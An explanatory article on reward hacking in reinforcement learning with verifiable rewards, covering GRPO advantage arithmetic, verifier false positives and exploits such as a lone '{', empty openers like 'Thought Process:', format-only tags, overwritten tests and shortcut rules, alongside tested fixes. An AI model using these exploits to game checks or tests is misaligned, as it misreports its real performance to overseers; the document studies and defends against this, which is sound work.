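# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and whether limiting training prevents it

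## What are verifiable rewards, and what counts as hacking them?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes code or a solution to a math problem, a program called the verifier accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted solutions more likely. But verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and training then reinforces whatever produced them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward through such flaws instead of by doing the task.

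RLVR developed over about a year. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common training algorithm for RLVR, but the paper's reward still came from a neural network trained to score answers. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training chat models, replaced the scoring network with a plain check and gave the method its name. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) then combined GRPO with rule-based checks on a large scale. During training, the company's R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural scoring networks for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to hacking in large runs. Many researchers assumed that a model could hardly game plain checks, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,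 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the list is in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Suppose also that the tests happen to use only lists of odd length.

At the start of a training step, the training software draws this problem, along with others, and has the current model answer it several times, say eight. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because sampling involves chance. Two of the programs handle every list correctly. A third sorts the list and returns the element in the middle, which is wrong for lists of even length, but it passes because no test contains such a list. The other five crash or return nonsense. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to the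 first three and 0 to the rest.

The third program is a false positive, a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. (A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects.)

GRPO then scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The score is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. An accepted program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.77. The last column of the table shows the advantages the same eight programs would have received with an error-free verifier.

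| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| One wrong program that passes the tests | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five wrong programs that fail the tests | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Finally, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The false positive receives the same advantage as the correct programs because the advantage is calculated only from the verifier's 1s and 0s. It also lowers the correct programs' advantage, which would have been a third larger without it. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then +0.625 and −0.375, and the false positive still receives the same advantage as the correct programs.

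In the basic form of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a response gets a single reward at its end, so every word-piece in it gets the same advantage. The line of code that ignores even-length lists therefore gets as much credit as the line that sorts the numbers. A passing response also gets a larger advantage when fewer others pass. If the flawed program had been the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

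A group in which all rewards are equal does not change the model's weights. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. Once every rollout for the median problem contains the same mistake and still passes, that problem no longer changes the weights, so the mistake remains.

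Many RLVR set-ups also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. Its name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the current model, of the logarithm of (probability now / probability at the start). *Tulu 3* writes the quantity to maximise as

reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 10 for a correct answer and β at 0.05, the values behind its final 8-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Imagine an opening phrase that always secures acceptance, and suppose that its share of responses goes from 1% to 90% while nothing else about the model changes. The divergence comes to about 3.8 and the penalty to about 0.19. If other responses earn nothing, the average reward has meanwhile risen by 8.9. A penalty of that size would hardly slow such a phrase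 down, and a much larger one would also tax real learning, since the formula measures distance and not correctness.

Use of the penalty varies widely. DeepSeek-AI set its coefficient to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent model rather than the original. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

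### Rules and models as answer checkers

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer using hand-written rules. These rules tend to err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a rule may treat as different answers. They tested three popular rule-based verifiers on model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, after checking them against human judgments. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were right, but the rules recognised only 86% of the right answers on average, and they did worse on the output of stronger models. To reduce such errors, the *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite its problems so that every answer was a whole number, which rules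 can compare more reliably.

Code rarely has one correct text to compare against, so the verifier runs the program on a set of tests. It tends to err by accepting incorrect programs rather than rejecting correct ones, because it can't detect faults that the tests don't cover, as in the median example.

A model-based verifier is a second language model that reads the response, usually beside the reference answer, and judges whether it is correct. It can recognise that 180 minutes equals three hours, but a response can also mislead it into accepting a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Huang and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid in which the model reconsiders only the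 answers that the rules have rejected. On a fixed set of answers, the hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct ones than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. Training is a harder test, because the model being trained writes the answers and each accepted mistake makes similar ones more likely.

### From a wrong answer to a hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the proxy reward, which training maximises, from the true reward, which the designer cares about. A policy is a way of acting, and for a language model it amounts to the probabilities the model gives to possible responses. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

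J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of behaviour looks like an improvement by the proxy and is really a loss.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy reward (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the two rewards never rank a pair of fixed cleaning plans in opposite orders, so an incomplete reward is not necessarily hackable.

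The proxy becomes hackable again once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. One that cleans the attic on half of all days, and does nothing else, scores 0.5 by both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models sample their responses at random, so an imperfect verifier should count as hackable in principle. The definition is strict, though, because a proxy counts as hackable if any such harmful switch exists, whether or not training would ever find it.

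For RLVR the proxy is the verifier reward, the average reward that the verifier gives. The true reward is true accuracy, the share of responses that really do the task, which takes a better judge than the verifier to measure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, connect the two through the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are false positives. If the verifier rejects no correct answers, then

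true accuracy = verifier reward × (1 − hacked share)

The clearest sign of reward hacking is verifier reward rising while true accuracy falls, but hacking can be well under way before this sign appears. Suppose training raises the verifier reward from 0.40 to 0.60. If the share of rewarded answers that are hacked grows from 10% to 50%, true accuracy falls from 0.36 to 0.30. If that share grows only to 30%, true accuracy rises from 0.36 to 0.42, even though the hacked share has tripled.

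An honest error can resemble hacking. The flawed median program may start as a sincere attempt that omits the even case and first passes by luck. It becomes a hack, even without any intention to cheat, when training has reinforced the omission, so that the model leaves out the even case because nothing rewards including it. Moya and colleagues call every accepted wrong response a hack, which is convenient for the mathematics but broader than ordinary usage.

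*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls label noise random if the probability of an error depends only on whether the response is right, as when a faulty verifier flips one verdict in five regardless of what the response contains. A model can't make a wrong response more likely to pass this kind of verifier by changing its wording or format. Systematic errors depend on something in the problem or the response, such as a keyword or a format, and when the trigger is in the response, a model can learn to produce it.

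Overfitting is the easiest to confuse with hacking, because it also makes the reward on training problems diverge from another measure of success. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on one set of competition problems. For the first five passes, success on those problems and accuracy on unseen ones rose together. By the twentieth pass, success on the training problems had risen from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on the unseen problems had stayed at around 72%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model solving familiar problems more reliably without getting better at new ones.

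A better judge can distinguish overfitting from hacking by regrading the training responses, which are correct under overfitting, whereas many are wrong under hacking. Testing on new problems is not enough if the same verifier grades them, since an exploit that works on the training problems may work just as well on the new ones.

Some writers use the term more broadly. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, count it as hacking when a model answers a medical question without the required reasoning, or puts the reasoning in the wrong place, even if the chosen option is correct. A correct answer of this kind is a hack only if the designer also wanted a sound argument, in which case the verifier has accepted a failure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking as another name for specification gaming and includes cases where the scoring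 rule is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a bug that lets the model bypass the challenge.

### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

Training length is measured in steps or epochs. A step is one update of the weights from a batch of rollouts, and an epoch is one full pass over the set of training problems. The number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size. With 8,000 problems, an epoch takes 500 steps at 16 problems per step, but about 63 steps at 128 problems per step. At eight rollouts per problem, the model writes 64,000 responses per epoch in both cases, but the smaller batch size gives about eight times as many weight updates, and each new batch comes from a model already updated on the previous one.

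Comparing published runs by epochs can mislead badly. In its experiments on GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school word problems, the *Tulu 3* team trained for about 13 epochs, or 100,000 responses. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for only 1.6 epochs but used about 5.3 million responses, more than fifty times as many, over 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step and 16 responses per problem.

Step counts are not always comparable either, because papers use "step" for both a round of rollouts and a single update. In *DAPO*, one round of rollouts feeds 16 updates, so the two counts differ by a factor of 16. DeepSeek-AI also uses "inner epoch" for a pass over a freshly generated batch of rollouts, not a pass over the problems.

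A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some step of training. Teams routinely go back to earlier checkpoints. For example, the *Tulu 3* team evaluated its models every 40 to 100 steps, and the ones it released all came from before the end of their runs. Ending training early, or choosing an earlier checkpoint afterwards, is called early stopping.

Skalse and colleagues describe a typical training run in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. If hacking starts late, a short run might capture the gains and avoid the damage, and a cap on training is easy to set. DeepSeek-AI used a similar limit in the last stage of training R1. It used rewards from a learned model of human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues left it to future work to establish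 when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. In RLVR, where the proxy is an automatic check, the practical question is whether limiting the number of epochs or steps prevents reward hacking.

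## How do wrong answers get past the answer checker?

A verifier has to find the final answer in a response and then decide whether it is right. Errors in either step can let a wrong response pass, and in programming tasks a model can sometimes change the tests. Hand-written rules, language models and test suites fail in different ways, so the exploits a model can learn depend heavily on the kind of verifier it trains against.

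### Rules, boxes and tags

In mathematics, rule-based verifiers seldom accept a wrong answer, largely because they accept few answers that differ in form from the reference answer. Huang and colleagues tested three such verifiers. The one from the training library verl mainly compares strings of characters. The other two, from the Qwen team and Hugging Face, also parse LaTeX, the notation models use for formulas, so they can match some equal expressions written in different forms. On a hard set of problems, the verl verifier accepted 78% of the right answers, the Qwen verifier 86% and the Hugging Face verifier 88%. On questions from physics, finance and other subjects, the figures fell to 35%, 58% and 47%. Even on those questions, at least 98% of the answers each verifier accepted were right.

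*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) reports the same trade-off on 750 responses to problems whose answers are especially hard to check. verl's simplest checker accepted 10.1% of the right answers and 0.3% of the wrong ones, while a more advanced verl checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. General-Verifier, a language model trained to check answers, accepted 49.5% of the right answers and 6.3% of the wrong ones. The paper also tests a reward model, which gives a score instead of a verdict. At its most lenient threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. At its strictest, it accepted 18.1% of the wrong ones.

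A checker's settings also strongly affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same set of correct answers rewritten in different forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found a false positive in one checker, which accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, as expected from a tolerance of one part in 10,000. A model gains little from this, because it has to get within one of the right answer first.

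Flaws in how the verifier finds the answer are more useful to a model. Models usually put the final answer in a LaTeX box, which the verifier searches for. If a rule accepted a response whenever any box matched the reference, a model unsure whether the answer was 12, 15 or 18 could box all three. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compares only the last box in its own accuracy checks, which limits the model to one guess.

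A checker is more likely to pass wrong answers if it accepts the reference number anywhere in the response, because small numbers turn up by chance in the working. In one small open test on GSM8K math problems, a language model read 500 responses from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and identified the answer each one actually gave. The "anywhere" rule accepted 192 responses, including 57 wrong ones. A rule that took the last number in the response accepted 133, including 5 wrong ones. A rule that counted only answers inside the requested tags accepted just 2 wrong responses, but it rejected 96 of the 140 right ones.

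The same test included a run that rewarded only format, so the model earned the full reward for putting anything in the answer tags. Over 100 steps, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. By step 20, compliance had already reached 0.968 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060. Nearly every rollout was then earning the same reward, so nothing pushed accuracy back up. In another run, which weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, both improved. These are single runs of a very small model, so the exact figures mean little, but a fall in accuracy this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

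Requiring answers in tags can also make progress look larger than it is. When the reward counted only correct answers inside the tags, the score rose from 0.100 to 0.270. Meanwhile, format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890, but accuracy under the last-number rule rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. The model was mostly learning to use the tags, so fewer correct answers were marked wrong. This isn't hacking, but the reward curve alone would suggest that the model had become much better at arithmetic.

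Tarek and Beheshti tried to repair a tag-based reward for medical questions by subtracting penalties when a model skipped the reasoning or put it outside its tags. With the penalties, violations fell from 23% to 5% of responses for a Qwen model on questions like those in training. For a Llama model, they fell from 11% to 6% on the same kind of question but rose from 32% to 36% on a different set. The evidence is weak because each test had 200 questions and the team counted violations with much the same rules that set the penalties.

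### A single bracket

Because rules reject so many right answers, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model to recognize them. They trained it on about 20,000 of its own judgments, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among the answers in a fixed test set that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were right from 68% to 73%.

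The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using different verifiers for the reward and always applying the rule-based check first. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 steps. To check whether the model had really improved, they sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers against the reference answers.

When the verifier was rules alone or the DeepSeek model before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average score stayed close to the training reward throughout. With the fine-tuned verifier, the two separated at the jump, and GPT-4o's average fell steeply towards the end of the run. Overfitting can't explain the gap, because both graders were marking answers to training problems. The fine-tuned verifier also failed on a second set of mathematics problems from about step 400, and on the mixed science questions from about step 200.

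Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or a long run of random characters. In one published example, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the model's entire answer was "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier took the 0.3 from the reference, described the model's answer as a set containing only 0.3, and concluded that such a set is equivalent to the number. In another example, the verifier copied out a string of gibberish and judged it equivalent to 2039191.

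Applying the rules first gave no protection, because when they correctly reject a bracket as an answer, it goes to the language model, which wrongly accepts it.

Huang and colleagues next built 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct, and tried them on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% of them on average, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning, so the training that made it better at judging ordinary answers also made it easier to fool. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2%, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

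xVerify was by far the most robust verifier, with its two versions accepting 0.1% and 0.4% of the fakes. It gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first, which Huang and colleagues call a discriminative verifier. They use "generative" for verifiers that write text before the verdict. They also used the larger xVerify in training, where the reward rose from 0.433 to 0.556 over 550 steps and stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's figure throughout.

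They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a fake answer can steer the text that a generative verifier writes, as the bracket did, but a verifier that gives its verdict directly writes no text to steer. Second, a verifier trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones may learn to ignore surface features unrelated to correctness. They did not test the two explanations separately, but another group's results are relevant to the first.

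### Empty openers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word-pieces). On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses were just the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct. The model collapsed completely within a single epoch, or one pass over the data, despite a KL penalty.

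Zhao and colleagues tested how commonly answer checkers accept strings that contain no answer. On five sets of questions, they tried ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. Every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest for any string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
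| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The general-purpose judges were told to reply only YES or NO, which left no written reasoning for a fake answer to steer. Several still failed badly, so the first of the two explanations can't fully account for xVerify's robustness. Asking for reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

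GPT-4o's weakness also matters for the bracket experiment, where it served as the trusted grader. If it wrongly accepted some of the fake answers, its average score would have been too high and the gap too small. The hacking may therefore have been worse than Huang and colleagues' curves show, but GPT-4o's leniency would not have created it.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted far fewer wrong answers when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from its prompt and showed it only the response and the reference answer. Its average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, paying little attention to the response. This may also be why the same model was so good at rejecting the 13 kinds of fake answer, since Huang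 and colleagues gave their untrained judges no question and told them to reject nonsense. Removing the question helped less on open-ended questions from many fields, where the average fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% and a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

As a more general fix, Zhao and colleagues retrained two Qwen models as judges on an existing set of 160,000 graded responses plus 20,000 fake ones. Each fake was the first sentence of a GPT-4o-mini solution, labeled NO. These sentences usually just announce what the solution will do. None of the ten test strings was among the fakes. The retrained judges accepted the test strings 0.1% and 0.8% of the time, and the smaller judge agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

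Much of that improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge trained on them without the fakes, accepted only 1.1%, against 12.6% for the Qwen model it started from. Adding the fakes helped most where Multi-sub RM was still weak, such as on the open-ended questions, where acceptance of "Thought process:" fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. Fine-tuning can therefore make a judge much harder to fool or, as with the bracket, easier to fool, and testing it on ordinary answers won't show which has happened.

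Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained judges on fixed strings, not as the reward in a new training run. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair that was tested in training. Fine-tuning a judge on strings known to fool it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse seen with the original judge. But a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

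### Which loophole a model finds

A flaw in the judge can harm training only if the model sometimes produces a response that triggers it. For example, the DeepSeek judge accepted many fake answers even before fine-tuning, but the model in training did not exploit this. Huang and colleagues guessed that the model was too weak to find the flaws.

Lyu and colleagues turned this guess into a number they could measure before training. They call it exposure, the expected count of rewarded fakes per step:

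exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and passes 63% of the time has an exposure of about 6.5, while one that always passes but appears once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of about 0.03.

The small Qwen model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also rarely produced such patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary responses fell into any of the 14 families of fake answer under study, and without added examples it exploited none of them in 300 steps. The researchers therefore mixed fake answers into the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning, using different amounts of each pattern. The model then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, whereas the pattern that the judge accepted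 most often did so in only 6. The experiments show more about which loophole a model finds when several are within reach than about how it first comes to write a fake answer.

They also compared the DeepSeek judge before and after fine-tuning, this time with the same starting models. The fine-tuned version accepted "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%. On hard problems, the models being trained exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, although the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers. The models did not exploit xVerify in any run.

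Newer judges are not always safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other strings. A test with a few well-known fake answers could easily miss a flaw that narrow. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems.

Blocking a known pattern helped little. Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern in each of four repeated runs. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the model exploited the same pattern as it had originally, which the rule didn't block. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken over, and a different one took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

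A broader check may last longer. Researchers working on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that act in simulated environments, trained an agent using the benchmark's verifier as a reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging part of the result and led it to accept failed attempts. The researchers added a check of the output's general style, rather than of particular strings, and saw no further hacking in their follow-up experiments.

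### When the model can reach the tests

In a mathematics task, the response is only text, and the model can't alter the reference answer. But in a programming task the verifier runs the model's code, so if that code can write to the test files or to the code that reports the result, it can make the tests pass without solving the task. Models have learned to do this in coding environments built to allow it.

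More ordinary failures come from gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accept 15.3% of one model's programs that a longer set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software, a program that kept searching for weaknesses found repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

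Gaps in the tests and tampering with them probably pose different risks in training. A gap usually affects only one problem, like the missing even-length lists in the median example, so a program that exploits it won't help with the next problem. Overwriting the tests works on every problem in the environment, as answering "{" does with a weak judge, so each success makes the model more likely to use the same trick on all of them.

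Better tests catch more wrong answers, but preventing tampering calls for keeping the tests and the grader out of the model's reach. Gupta and Joshi report that securing the graders this way in a benchmark of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering success on the tasks. Wrong answers can get past even a formal proof checker such as Lean. It guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to translate the problem into that statement, and a faulty translation can be trivial to prove.

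The table lists the main exploits with the fixes that researchers have tried or that follow directly from the flaw.

| Exploit | Verifier affected | Visible sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several boxed answers, or the right number somewhere in the working | Rules that accept any match | Many candidates and no clear final answer | Compare only the last box |
| Correct tags around a wrong answer | Rewards for format | Compliance near 100% while accuracy falls | Give correctness most of the weight |
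| A lone symbol or gibberish | Generative verifiers | Sudden jump in reward, unreadable responses | Discriminative verifier |
| An empty opener | Language models as judges | Very short, nearly identical responses | Retrain on truncated solutions; omit the question in mathematics |
| Code-like strings in an agent's actions | Language models judging agents | Increasingly complex strings | General check of style |
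| A wrong program that fits the tests | Test suites with gaps | Failure on additional tests | More thorough tests |
| Overwritten tests or grader | Tests within the model's reach | Changes to test or grading files | Keep both out of reach |

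## Can a model earn the reward with a right answer it did not work out?

A verifier that never misjudged a final answer would reject the lone bracket and the empty opener. But it would still reward a response with the right answer and the wrong reasoning, because it checks only the answer. Models produce such responses, sometimes by luck and sometimes, it seems, by recalling an answer from earlier training.

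### Right answers from unsound working

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 200 steps, rewarding only correct final answers. Doctoral students then read its solutions to problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500 and two other competition sets. Of the 403 solutions with a correct final answer, they judged 152, or 38%, to be unsound. The researchers sorted the faults into six kinds:

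| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for numerator plus denominator (29 either way) | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Jumping from confused working to the correct answer | 21 |
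| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one example of a Miracle Step, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies a certain equation. It tried two pairs and ran into contradictions. It then wrote down the right pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without showing a derivation, checked the case n = 1 and declared the problem solved.

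To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had taken a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems where its solution had other faults. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time.

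The researchers think the model memorized many of these answers in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They also concede that the link is only a correlation. A model can narrow down the possibilities without remembering anything. For a problem whose answer is 540, for example, its candidates included 480, 600 and 1,080, all plausible-looking multiples of 60. (Truncating a model's reasoning to see whether it already has the answer is a related test, which can help to detect hacking during training.)

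Larger models of the time also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. The team picked 32 problems that the small model had solved only in this way. Among the correct answers, human readers found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems, because the selection favoured problems that lend themselves to shortcuts. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, because that model left out many of its steps.

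### Paying for the working

Mang and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. The rubrics gave points for things like checking that an operation was allowed and linking each step to the next, but did not prescribe a method. The researchers trained a second 4-billion-parameter model to mark solutions against the rubrics, and used its mark as the new reward.

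The main result uses Verified Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the model trained on final answers and 62.6% for the one trained on rubrics. Ordinary Pass@1024, which checks only the final answer, was also higher for the rubric-trained model, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and one success in 1,024 attempts shows only that a model can solve a problem occasionally.

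The human labels show a much smaller change. After rubric training, 153 of 457 correct answers (33%) still had unsound working, compared with 38%. Gemini's count of Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, but it excluded solutions Gemini had given full marks, so it covered only faults the rubrics could catch. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions had become longer and left more room for slips.

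Even among the solutions the rubric marker gave ten out of ten, 17.6% were unsound. The marker is also a language model, so longer training might teach the model it marks to write working that only looks rigorous.

### A list in place of a rule

In other tasks, the shortcut is visible in the output. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model is given a description of some trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

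A simple verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the correct labels. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. It accepts the red-car rule, but also accepts "train 0 is eastbound", which repeats the label without explaining it.

Their remedy, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same answer again after renaming the trains and cars. Train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2, but the colours stay the same. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it refers to a train name that no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It would miss a long "rule" that identifies each train by its full description, since renaming leaves the descriptions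 unchanged.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty:

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Hardest tier solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
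| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 (three sizes) | No | 2–7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5 and three GPT-4 models | Presumably not | 0–14% | 0 |

Half of GPT-5 nano's shortcuts came from the hardest tier, where it used one on 184 of 250 puzzles. Some shortcuts were harder to spot than a plain list. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, but its conditions only named individual cars.

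The table only partly supports Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Nearly all the shortcuts come from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, whose training methods the researchers had to assume. Two of the three OLMo models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI that certainly had RLVR, took none. Of the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models, OLMo-3.1 had the same set-up as OLMo-3 but more RLVR, and it took 13 shortcuts while OLMo-3 took none. That is a small number from a single pair of models, but it fits the idea that longer training gives a model more chance to find a shortcut.

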